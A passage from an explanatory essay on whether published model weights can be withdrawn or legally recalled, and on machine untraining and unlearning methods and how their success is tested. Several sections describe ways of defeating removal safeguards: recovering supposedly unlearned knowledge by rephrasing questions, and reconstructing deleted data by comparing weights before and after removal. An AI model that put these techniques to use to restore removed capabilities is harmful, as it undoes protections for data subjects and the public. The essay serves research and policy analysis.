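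The mistaken release therefore probably did little harm, judged by the test the team had skipped. But Microsoft did not have that result when it published the weights, and if the test had revealed a serious fault, deleting them would have been no more effective. Microsoft could have taken a hosted model offline, tested it, and restored it on Thursday.

### The chance that every copy disappears

Suppose that 1,000 people or organisations each hold a copy of a withdrawn model, and the developer asks them all to delete it. They are unusually obliging, so each does so with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

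0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043, or about 0.004%.

If 1,000 holders each have one copy of a published model, and each independently deletes it with a probability of 0.99, the chance that every copy is deleted is about one in 23,000. On average, ten copies remain. For a 50% chance of removing every copy, each holder would have to delete with a probability of about 0.9993, and for a 95% chance, about 0.99995.

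The result depends strongly on the number of holders. With the same probability of 0.99 per holder, the chance that no copy survives is about 90% for ten holders and about 37% for a hundred. A developer that has shared weights with ten partners under contract may reasonably hope to have every copy deleted, though it might struggle to verify the deletions.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

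- Each holder has one copy, and deleting it includes any backups.
- The developer can reach every holder.
- Nobody makes a new copy after the withdrawal.
- All holders are equally likely to delete.
- They decide independently.

The first three favour the developer. WizardLM-2 violated the third within hours, when people responded to the withdrawal by making mirrors.

The fourth also favours the developer, though less obviously. For any given average probability of deletion, the chance that everyone deletes is highest when all holders are equally willing. Suppose 999 holders are certain to delete and one archivist is certain not to. The average probability is then 0.999, which is higher than 0.99, but the chance of removing every copy is zero.

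The assumption that holders act independently is the one most likely to make the estimated chance of complete removal too low. If 800 of the holders are repositories on one site, the site's operator can remove them all with one decision. In the extreme case, where a single decision covers every copy, the chance of complete removal is 99%. The real situation is between these extremes, with many copies on a few large sites and the rest on private machines. A withdrawal may therefore remove a large share of the copies quickly and almost none after that.

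### What withdrawal still achieves

Withdrawing a model may be worth a great deal even if some copies remain, depending on where the harm comes from. If the model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a withdrawal that reaches most of them prevents most of the harm. If the worry is that one capable and determined person will use the model for an attack, removing 99% of the copies may prevent very little, because that person is the least likely to delete theirs.

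Withdrawal makes a model harder to find. In a comment to the NTIA, GitHub pointed out that most things posted publicly online remain obscure, and that a model becomes widely available only when platforms help people discover it. This argument seems strong for a minor model. If a student's fine-tune with thirty downloads disappears from Hugging Face, few people will look for it.

The argument is weaker for a famous model. Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024. Comfy-Org offers the weights again in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and states that its file has the same hash as Runway's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Longpre and colleagues list two repositories with that model's name among the most downloaded of all models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads. Both must be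 re-uploads, because the original dates from 2022. Anyone who searched for the withdrawn model by name would have found it.

Runway's deletion did cause trouble, mostly for people who had done nothing wrong. Diffusers, a widely used code library for running image models, looked up some of its settings on the deleted page. dn6 warned other users that part of the loading process would fail for anyone without a cached copy, and suggested pointing the software to another repository. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 complained of being unable to proceed because they could not see or accept the licence. The answer was to use a different repository with the same content. Both problems lasted only until someone supplied a new address.

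Withdrawal also works on hosts that cooperate. A company that serves a model to thousands of customers can immediately end their access through its service, whether or not the developer asks. DeepInfra's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* announces that the company has replaced the model because few customers used it, and that requests are now redirected to a different one. Customers who wanted the original must find another host or run it themselves.

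Hosts do not always act quickly on requests to remove a model. They sometimes have good reason, because a site that removed models at the first complaint would let companies take down their competitors' models. *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on Hugging Face, concerns an earlier request to take down a Runway model over an intellectual property dispute between Runway and Stability AI. Hugging Face did not know what the companies had agreed. It marked the repository as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request, and reserved the right to disable it later.

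Sites also have many models to search through. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many other models without safeguards remained. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed re-uploads, so deleting an original leaves, on average, more than two compressed copies. But three accounts had made 52% of the re-uploads, so Hugging Face could remove about half of them by acting against those accounts. The calculation above leaves out this kind of dependence between copies. It makes removal easier only if the host acts, and the files stay down only until someone else uploads them again.

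When one site removes a model, another may keep it. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined image models that their makers advertised for purposes that the large hosting sites prohibit or restrict. They found 8,318 such models on one archive site, including 997 (12%) that had disappeared from the site where they first appeared, so those removals had not made the models unavailable. The 12% is not the share of removed models that survive, which would depend on how many removed models the archive lacks.

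Some distributors avoid relying on any one host. Mistral published an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, which has users send pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central page to delete. Pirate Face's *The permanence layer for sovereign AI* advertises open models shared this way and promises that nobody can ever take them down. The promise is somewhat exaggerated, because a file becomes unavailable if everyone who has it disconnects. That seems unlikely for a popular model and quite likely for an obscure one.

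Copies of a withdrawn model also go without support. The developer stops answering questions and repairing faults, and the code around the model gradually changes until the old files no longer work with it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models and people who use them about their three main concerns. Dependence on unmaintained models was among them for 22% of one group and 9.5% of the other. A business that needs a reliable product will abandon an unsupported model sooner than a hobbyist will, and those who keep using it can be left with known faults.

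The hardware that large models need is perhaps the best reason to expect withdrawal to have some effect. The NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands are more likely to work. Few people can afford the processors for the largest open models, so most who want to use one must go through a host or rent machines. If the main hosts agreed to stop offering a model, its use would probably fall sharply.

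Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of downloads. Many of these run on an ordinary computer, so people can use them even if data centres refuse to run them. A company that rents out processors may also not know which model a customer has loaded. Withdrawal is therefore likely to work best for the largest models, soon after release, before many people have made smaller versions.

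These effects don't fall selectively on the people a developer would want to stop. A company with a legal department deletes the model when asked, but someone who intends to misuse it is under no such pressure. A researcher who needs the model to repeat an old experiment loses time looking for it. Comfy-Org lists testing old models among its reasons for keeping Stable Diffusion 1.5 available.

### What the law can order

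A regulator or court can order someone to delete a model, with a fine or heavier penalty for refusing, but only if it can identify that person and has authority over them. To restrict access to Claude Fable 5, the US government needed to instruct only Anthropic, but no single instruction would work for published weights.

**The EU AI Act.** Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. It defines recall as any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a recall that retrieves hardly any copies is still legally a recall.

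The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. On a plain reading, someone who runs a model at home as a hobby is not a deployer, so the definition of recall does not cover their copy.

These definitions concern AI systems, which are usually complete products. For general-purpose models, such as large language models, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request, where necessary and appropriate, that the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so practice has had little time to develop.

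Article 93 binds the provider that placed the model on the EU market, even if that provider is based outside the EU. The provider can remove the model from its own download page and hosted service, and can use its contracts to recall the copies its partners hold. For everyone else's copies, it can do little more than announce the recall and ask hosting sites to help.

Someone who modifies a model may become the provider of a new one, and the Commission could then address that person directly. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a modifier as a provider only if the modification took more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. An ordinary fine-tune takes a tiny fraction of that, so the makers of most derivatives would fall outside Article 93.

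**US orders to delete models.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required several companies to delete models built with improperly obtained or misused data. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, had to delete the facial-recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos, along with the photos it had kept after users closed their accounts.

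Under a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete data its app had collected from children under 13 without proper parental consent, destroy any algorithms derived from that data and pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from a facial-recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, along with algorithms developed from those images, and to instruct third parties to do the same.

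Deleting the whole model avoids the difficult problem of removing only the influence of the offending data, and it is practical when the company holds every copy. An FTC order binds the named company and, in general, people who act together with it and know of the order. The Rite Aid order goes a little further because it required the company to pass on the deletion demand to third parties, but Rite Aid could do that only for those it could identify. A stranger who had downloaded such a model from a public site would not be bound merely because the company that trained it was. None of the three companies had published its weights, so this has not been tested under their orders.

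The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that if a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a national regulator may impose a fine, limit the processing or order the developer to erase the data. If other measures are not enough and erasing the model is proportionate, the regulator may order the developer to erase the model itself.

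The opinion guides regulators but is not itself an order. An order under it would bind a controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Both the company that trained the model and a company that downloaded and used it can be controllers. The Board expects a company using a downloaded model to check appropriately whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. Data-protection law can therefore directly reach copies held by other businesses, though only one business at a time, whereas Article 93 and the FTC's orders generally do not reach those copies directly.

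The law does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, meaning one where the chance of getting personal data out is insignificant, as long as no other personal data is involved. It also does not cover purely personal or household activity. It will therefore often not apply to someone who keeps a copy on a laptop for private use. It will often not apply to a foreign company that has no dealings with people in Europe either.

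A developer can also try to recall a model through the licence under which it published the weights. Meta's Llama licences let Meta end the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. These terms bind the people who accepted the licence, and they give Meta no general right to recall the model from users who comply.

Many licences give the developer even less control. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, grants copyright permission perpetually and irrevocably. The MIT licence has no clause for ending the permission it grants. According to Laufer and colleagues, permissive licences, chiefly these two, make up over 60% of the licences reported on Hugging Face. A developer that chose Apache 2.0 can take down its own page, but others already have permission to keep the model and pass it on.

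In Stable Diffusion's original licence, the developer reserved the right to restrict use remotely if someone broke the terms, and to update the model electronically. The developer also asked users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. But a plain file of weights gives the developer no way to restrict or update it remotely, so the clause depends on users' cooperation.

Enforcement is difficult even when the licence is clear. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. To terminate a licence for breach, the developer must first learn of the breach, but it can no longer monitor how the model is used once it has published the weights. It must then find a court with authority over the user, and that court may have to decide whether copyright protects a list of numbers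 produced by software, a question that is still unsettled.

Licence terms also change as people modify and republish models. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to carry more permissive licences than the models they came from, sometimes in conflict with the original terms. Someone who downloads such a derivative may never have seen the licence the original developer wants to enforce.

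## What does it take to untrain a model?

Suppose the letter-writing company holds the only copy of its model, and a customer, Anna, asks it to delete her letters. The company can erase them from its dataset and wait for the backups to expire, but it has already trained the model on them. It could destroy the whole model, as the FTC has ordered other companies to do. To remove only what Anna's letters contributed and keep the rest, it has to untrain the model.

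### Why nobody can look up an example's influence

A database stores Anna's record in a known place, so deleting it leaves the other records unchanged. Her letters have no such place in a model, because each training step slightly changes many weights, and the size and direction of each change depend on the weights left by earlier steps.

A model with a single weight is enough to show the problem. The weight is the model's estimate of how many lines a letter has. It starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to the true length of one letter. Anna's letter has 4 lines, so the weight moves to 2. Ben's has 8, so the weight moves up by 3, to 5. Without Anna's letter, Ben's would have moved the weight from 0 to 4. If the company subtracts the 2 that Anna's letter added, it gets 3 instead of 4, because her letter also reduced the step that Ben's letter caused from 4 to 3.

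*SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (Oualha, 2025) describes a method that does this kind of subtraction. The developer saves the change from every batch of examples and later reverses the changes from batches that contained deleted examples. The paper lists this method as exact, but it gives the wrong answer even for a model with one weight trained on two letters, unless the deleted letter came last.

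Real training also involves chance. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that software draws the batches at random and that parallel processors may finish in a different order each time. Training twice on the same data can therefore produce different weights, and in principle two different datasets can lead to the same weights.

### What the result should match

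The usual target for untraining is a model trained from scratch on the dataset without the forget set. Because of the randomness, this describes a range of possible models, some more likely than others. Untraining is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining would. A weaker definition, which researchers adapted from the study of data privacy, allows a small difference:

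Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

- D is the full dataset, S is the forget set, and D∖S is what remains of D without S.
- A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is the retrained one.
- U is the untraining procedure. It starts from the original model and may use S and D.
- R is any collection of possible models, such as all those that would misread a certain letter. Pr[… ∈ R] is the probability of ending up with one of them, and both lines must hold for every R.
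- ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The number e is about 2.718, so if ε is 0.1, the limit is e^0.1, or about 1.105.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which matters mostly for rare outcomes.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, and retraining would produce a model that misreads the letter in 20% of runs. The untraining procedure must then produce such a model in about 18.0% to 22.2% of runs. If ε and δ are both zero, the definition requires exact untraining.

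There is more than one way to train a model without the forget set. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, deleted the same examples from a small language model's training run in several ways, such as leaving blanks in their places or moving later examples up to fill the gaps. The runs used the same remaining data but ended with different weights. A developer who promises an exact match to a model trained without the forget set therefore has to specify which rerun they mean.

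### Untraining and unlearning

A model that has been made to match one retrained without the deleted examples can still get those examples right. Suppose the company's model also sorts letters by subject, and one of Anna's letters asks for a refund. If the company trained many models on a dataset that included this letter, 95% of them would sort it correctly. Without the letter, 90% would, because the dataset has plenty of other refund requests. Perfect untraining therefore lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.90.

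The difference between the two probabilities, 0.05, is the letter's memorization score. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use this score in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* to explain when untraining has an effect. The score is high for odd examples, such as a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model can learn that label only by training on that picture, so untraining the picture should change the model's answer. Untraining an ordinary refund letter should change very little.

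Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a developer can leave the model as it is if the forget set contains only examples with very low scores. Whether a score of 0.05 is low enough depends on how strictly the developer applies the definition. Of the original models, 5% misread Anna's letter, compared with 10% of the retrained ones. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.001, the definition allows at most about 5.6% of the retrained models to misread the letter when 5% of the original models do, so leaving the model as it is does not meet the definition.

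Now suppose the company wants the model to stop writing rude replies. Its staff find 200 rude replies in the old letters and use them as the forget set, but miss another 2,000. Perfect untraining would produce a model that had still learned rudeness from those 2,000. The company wants unlearning, for which Triantafillou and colleagues propose a different reference. Their reference is a model trained without any example of the behaviour, including those the staff missed. They write it as A(D∖S^full), where S^full is the complete set of such examples. An unlearning method therefore has to generalise from the 200 replies it receives to the rest. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, untraining methods failed catastrophically when given only some of a dataset's corrupted examples.

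The target of unlearning is also harder to specify. Triantafillou and colleagues call their definition a sketch and concede that in practice a developer may be unable to list every example of a behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that forgets Stephen King should forget his biography, the plots of his books, quotations from them, or the film adaptations as well. They consider this a policy choice, and want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely listed forget set. The two position papers, both from the same year, use "unlearning" for different things, so readers have to check what each author compares the result with.

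Researchers also disagree about how small an influence must be before it counts as removed. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can change the model. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that a model trained this way already meets the (ε,δ) definition for one deleted example, so the developer needs to do nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach because the example keeps a small influence, and a limit of zero would prevent the model from learning at all. The dispute seems mostly academic when one customer's example is deleted, but it matters more for a thousand deletions because the standard guarantee weakens with each one.

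### Retraining all or part of the model

The simplest exact method is to delete the forget set and train again from scratch. It needs no special theory, and the developer can show the customer or a regulator what it did. But retraining takes as much time and compute as the original run. A company that receives a deletion request every week cannot repeat a three-month run for each one, although it can collect requests and retrain once a year.

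Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer has to use it from the start:

1. Split the data at random into shards, say ten, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard and let no information pass between them. Anna's letter then influences only one of the ten models.
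3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice and save a checkpoint, then continue on the first two slices together and save another, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard.
4. When someone uses the system, give the input to all ten models and take a majority vote, or average the probabilities they assign to each answer.

To delete Anna's letter, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain it, loads the checkpoint saved just before that slice, and retrains only that shard's model from there, without the letter.

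The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A random deletion misses a given shard with probability 0.9, so ten deletions all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. On average, the developer therefore has to retrain about 6.5 of the ten shards. With 30 deletions, the average is 9.6. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when a batch contains fewer than about three times as many deletions as there are shards. If the developer instead handles each request as it arrives, ten requests mean retraining ten shards in total, the same amount of data as one complete rerun. Slicing helps less than sharding. It makes retraining after a single deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average, because the developer nearly always has to repeat the later stages, which cover the most data.

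In the 2019 experiments, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions. The share of photographs whose correct category was among the system's top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each model was trained on too few photographs of each category to learn it well.

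Bourtoule and colleagues reduced this loss by starting from a model already trained on public data and using SISA only for the further training. With ten shards, top-five accuracy on another image dataset fell by less than one percentage point. But the developer can then delete only examples used in the further training, since SISA wasn't used in the first stage.

### Exact removal from large language models

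All of these were small models that sorted things into categories. Ten models can easily vote on the subject of a letter, but it is less obvious how they should vote on a three-paragraph reply. Running ten large language models for every request would also be expensive. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact removal computationally infeasible for large language models and SISA's overhead prohibitive at that scale.

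This seems right for a large model's original training but too sweeping for fine-tuning. If the letter-writing company fine-tuned a downloaded model on its own letters, it can go back to the downloaded weights and repeat the fine-tuning without Anna's letters. This ordinary retraining costs only as much as the first fine-tuning did.

Abdullah X's system can sometimes remove examples from a model without repeating all of its training. During training, the system records which examples went into each step, the random seeds and the size of the adjustments. After a deletion request, it returns to the last checkpoint before the first affected step and replays the rest, with blanks in place of the deleted examples. Abdullah X tested the system on further training of Pythia, a publicly available language model with 2.8 billion weights, deleting 1,013 of 20,256 examples at random. The replay matched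 a separate reference run bit for bit. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison could have missed a mistake common to both.

This replay took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run, so it saved almost nothing. The system has to replay the run from the earliest deletion onward, which on average means half the run for one deletion at a random point and about m/(m + 1) of it for m deletions, or 95% for 20. In a smaller model, deletions that all came late required replaying only about 41%. The system also needs a record that the developer kept during the original run. Abdullah X tested it only on single processors, whereas large models train on many at once.

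Other exact methods restrict where the model can store what it learns from private data. Abdullah X lists systems that keep groups of examples in separate add-on components or separately tuned prompts, so the developer needs to redo only the affected part. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes a similar approach for images, which stores information about individual examples in a separate memory. After the researchers disconnected this memory, tests of the remaining network did little better than guessing at whether it had trained on the deleted pictures.

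None of these demonstrations covers the original training of a large language model on trillions of words. A developer who wants to remove one book's influence from that training must either retrain the model at full cost or accept approximate removal.

### Approximate methods

Most approximate methods for language models start from the finished weights and train a little more. The loss is the error that ordinary training reduces. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. By itself this often damages the rest of the model, so a variant called gradient difference also lowers the loss on a sample of the data the developer wants to keep. It minimises

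loss on retained data − λ × loss on forget set,

where λ sets how much forgetting counts against preserving.

Raising the loss on a deleted example can move a model further from what it would have been without that example. In the one-weight model, the weight is 5 and Anna's letter has 4 lines. Without her letter in training, the weight would be 4. Gradient ascent makes the guess for her letter worse by pushing the weight up to 5.5 and beyond, away from 4.

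These methods can still work well for suppressing a behaviour. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods for stopping three code-writing models, with one to three billion weights, from suggesting outdated commands. It tested them on more than 7,000 cases in which the original model had produced the outdated command. Plain gradient ascent suppressed the commands strongly but also disrupted the models' other code. Negative preference optimization, a gentler method, trains the model to disfavour the unwanted output while limiting how far it moves from the original. It preserved more of the other code but suppressed the outdated commands less. Gradient difference gave the best balance. The study defined success as no longer writing the old command, so it provides little evidence on whether the models matched retrained ones.

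A second family of methods estimates what the weights would have been. If training has reached the lowest possible loss, the developer can approximate the retrained weights as

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. H describes how sharply the loss on the remaining data curves as the weights change, so multiplying by its inverse allows larger changes where the remaining data constrains the weights less. For very simple models the formula is exact. If the best guess for letters of 4, 8 and 12 lines is their average, 8, then removing the 12-line letter gives g = −4 and H = 2, and the new guess is 8 − 4/2 = 6, the average of the other two. In a large network, H has as many rows and columns as there are weights, so developers have to approximate it. Training also rarely stops exactly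 at the lowest loss. Bourtoule and colleagues discuss a version that adds random noise to hide the remaining error, and judged it effective mainly for simple models such as linear regression.

Other methods alter the model's internal representations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. They train the model to produce scrambled or uninformative numbers for text on the unwanted subject, so that later layers receive little usable information. A retrained model would instead process that text like any other unfamiliar text, so Yoon and colleagues classify these methods as obfuscation. They also don't count training a model to refuse, or placing filters around it, as machine unlearning. A filter may be enough for a company that only wants to keep its hosted model from giving certain answers, but the company should not tell Anna that it has removed her letters.

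Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that methods which use only gradients from the forget set cannot reliably match a retrained model, because the order of training matters. If Ben's letter had come before Anna's, the single weight would have ended at 4 instead of 5. To match retraining, the original model has to move from 5 to 4, while the reordered model should not move at all. Gradient ascent leaves the reordered model at 4 but moves the original to 5.5, then 6.25, so the gap between them grows by half at each step. Yu and colleagues prove that the gap grows exponentially in this way for a class of linear models. They then fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in different orders and applied the same forgetting procedure to each. The change in scores on school mathematics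 problems differed by over 20 percentage points between orders. Models trained on the forget set last generally forgot it most slowly.

The proof assumes that both models have the same target. If the developer defines the target as a rerun of training in the original order, the two targets can differ, which weakens the argument. The proof also does not apply to methods that use the retained data, such as gradient difference, or that prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA.

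### How a developer can check its own copy

Developers could check untraining by comparing the result with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, but a developer who had the retrained model could use it instead. Researchers therefore make the comparison on a small scale. In TOFU, a widely used test, they fine-tune a model on facts about 200 invented authors, whom no model can have known beforehand, and then try to make it forget some of them. They compare the probabilities that the resulting model and a retrained one give to right and wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later studies use TOFU without the retrained model and count any failure to answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question would then score perfectly, although a retrained model would often make a reasonable guess.

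Another common check is a membership test, which estimates whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Suppose the model's average loss is 1.2 on Anna's letters and 2.0 on similar letters that were not in its training data. The lower loss suggests that it trained on hers. After successful untraining, both averages should be about 2.0. If the loss on Anna's letters rises to 6.0, the company has overcorrected, and the unusually high loss may reveal that it deleted them. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports that a membership test classified 99% of the forget set as not in the training data, and concludes that the method had effectively removed the information. The figure supports this conclusion only if a retrained model gets about the same score.

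Even a perfect result on a membership test does not prove that a model has lost a capability. If the company untrains 200 of the 2,200 rude replies, the test may find no sign of those 200 while the model remains as rude as before. Triantafillou and colleagues consider the test suitable for checking untraining but not for checking the unlearning of a dangerous behaviour, because it examines only the listed examples. To check unlearning, a developer has to test the model on new examples of the same behaviour. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) separates the two questions by testing examples that the method targeted, related examples that it did not target, and unrelated examples.

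Evaluators can also make the reverse mistake and overlook influence that remains. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained without permission on someone else's worked solutions to mathematics problems. After an attempt to remove the solutions, the model no longer reproduces them but still solves difficult problems of every kind. If a model retrained without the solutions could not solve such problems, the solutions still influence the first model, and testing it on the original questions would not reveal this.

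Membership tests can also be hardly better than guessing when applied to large language models, according to evidence cited in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026). In those cases, a model could pass the test before anyone had tried to remove anything from it.

Goel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set. The classifier still worked after all the major forgetting methods they tried, even where the usual scores suggested success. Some of this may be because the classifier recognises the subject of the texts. If the forget set is about particular authors, it may be able to do that even in a model that never trained on those texts. The result is evidence that untraining failed only to the extent that the classifier does better than it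 would on a retrained model. Goel and colleagues did find, however, that the amount of information that survives correlates with how easily known attacks can reconstruct the deleted text.

In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones. They altered the deleted pictures too slightly for a person to notice and looked for versions that the unlearned model still recognised but a retrained one did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, over 7% of the deleted pictures left such traces. Further training against the altered pictures reduced the traces. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable even if a method meets the (ε,δ) definition, unless ε and δ are zero.

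Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) tested three methods on data already altered to make it hard to learn from. None consistently reduced the success of membership tests to the level of a retrained model. Judging by accuracy, some models appeared to have forgotten the original, unaltered examples, yet they leaked at least as much about membership as before.

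Exact removal can leak information too. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared an image classifier's answers before and after a SISA deletion. Using only these answers, an attack classified pictures as deleted, retained or never used with an overall accuracy of 95.6%. Even if the new model is exactly what retraining would have produced, someone who saved the old model's answers can still work out whose data the company removed. A company that hosts its model can make this harder by handling many deletions at once and retraining on new data at the same time, so that a change in the answers has several possible causes.

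If Anna wants proof, the final weights cannot provide it, because a model that never saw her letters could have the same weights. Bourtoule and colleagues, like Abdullah X, rely instead on evidence about the procedure. The company would have to show which checkpoint it started from, which data it used and what software it ran. It would also need to handle these records carefully, because a list of deleted examples that names customers would preserve some of what Anna asked the company to erase.

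## Can untraining reach copies that are already public?

Untraining produces a new set of weights and leaves the old file unchanged. Suppose the letter-writing company had published its model before Anna asked it to remove her letters. Even if the company now untrains the model perfectly, everyone who downloaded it earlier still has the version trained on her letters.

The corrected version is a complete remedy only if the removal works and every holder installs the new version and deletes the old one. Installing the new version does not delete the old one. If 1,000 people hold the company's model, 600 install the corrected version, and 300 of those delete the old one, the company could truthfully announce that most holders had switched, but 700 copies of the old model would remain.

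*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper was written. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for all its users, but it could not make anyone install a corrected gpt-oss-120b.

People who hold a derivative would have more work. Someone who fine-tuned the company's model has to repeat the fine-tuning from the corrected weights, which is possible only if they kept their own data. Someone who distilled it has a model that learned from outputs Anna's letters had influenced. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) extends SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data, to distillation. When the developer deletes an example from a teacher model's data,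 the method also retrains the part of the student model that learned from that teacher. This saves work only because the developer decided beforehand which teachers would train which part of the student. A stranger who trains a model on a published model's outputs has no such arrangement with the developer and may never hear about the deletion.

### A person, a book and a capability

Anna's request is technically the easiest to carry out, because the company can repeat its fine-tuning without her letters. But strangers who have copies of the old model would have to switch to the new one and delete the old one, and they have no particular reason to care about Anna.

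Publishing the corrected version may even draw attention to Anna's letters. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that reconstruct deleted data by comparing a model before and after the deletion. The same comparison can help an attacker work out which of the remaining examples were in the training data. A company that hosts its model can keep both sets of weights private, but anyone can compare two published sets number by number. If the old model reveals very little about Anna on its own, publishing a version that differs only in the removal of her letters might do her more harm than good.

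Anna might instead want the model to lose everything about her, including what it learned from other people's letters. That requires unlearning. Li and colleagues found that a language model's internal representations of two people or things can overlap even when they have no obvious connection, so removing one degrades what the model can say about the other. They mainly worry that someone could exploit this by using permitted deletion requests to damage the model's knowledge of a target they never name. Published weights make this easier because anyone can measure the overlaps directly. People who hold copies also have a reason to keep the old version if the new one is worse at something they need.

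The goal of removal is less clear for a copyrighted book. If a novelist objects to the use of her text, the developer can try to untrain it, but the model may still be able to retell the plot from reviews and summaries. To prevent that, the developer has to unlearn the story as a whole.

Untraining also has to address facts that can be inferred from other facts. A model that no longer directly recalls that two characters are brothers can still infer it if it has learned that they have the same parents. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with invented family relationships, where fully removing one fact could require removing more than ten. It tested four methods on four language models and 55 target facts. On average, no method removed at least 80% of the facts it needed to remove while keeping accuracy on the other facts at 80% or higher.

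*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes researchers' attempt to make a model forget the world of Harry Potter. Other researchers later recovered information about that world in several ways, including simply changing the format of the questions.

Users may be somewhat more likely to adopt a corrected version of the model if it removes a book than if it removes Anna's letters. A business that sells access to the model has reason to fear a copyright claim, so it may well switch. Private users would probably keep the old version, but most of the novelist's financial loss may come from the businesses.

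Someone who wants a dangerous capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, will keep the old version of the model instead of adopting the new one, and can copy it as often as they like. Even a perfect removal method would therefore do little once the model is public, so the developer has to remove the capability before anyone else has the weights.

### Does removal before publication last?

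Before publication, the developer holds every copy, so it can adopt the new version and delete the old one. But if it then publishes the new version, the removal also has to survive further training by people who download the weights. The tamper resistance of a safeguard in the weights is how well it survives such changes.

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights or only hides it. They define removal using mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If θ is the original set of weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the answer to a question, then the method has removed the answer only if

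I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the organization had been founded in 1949.

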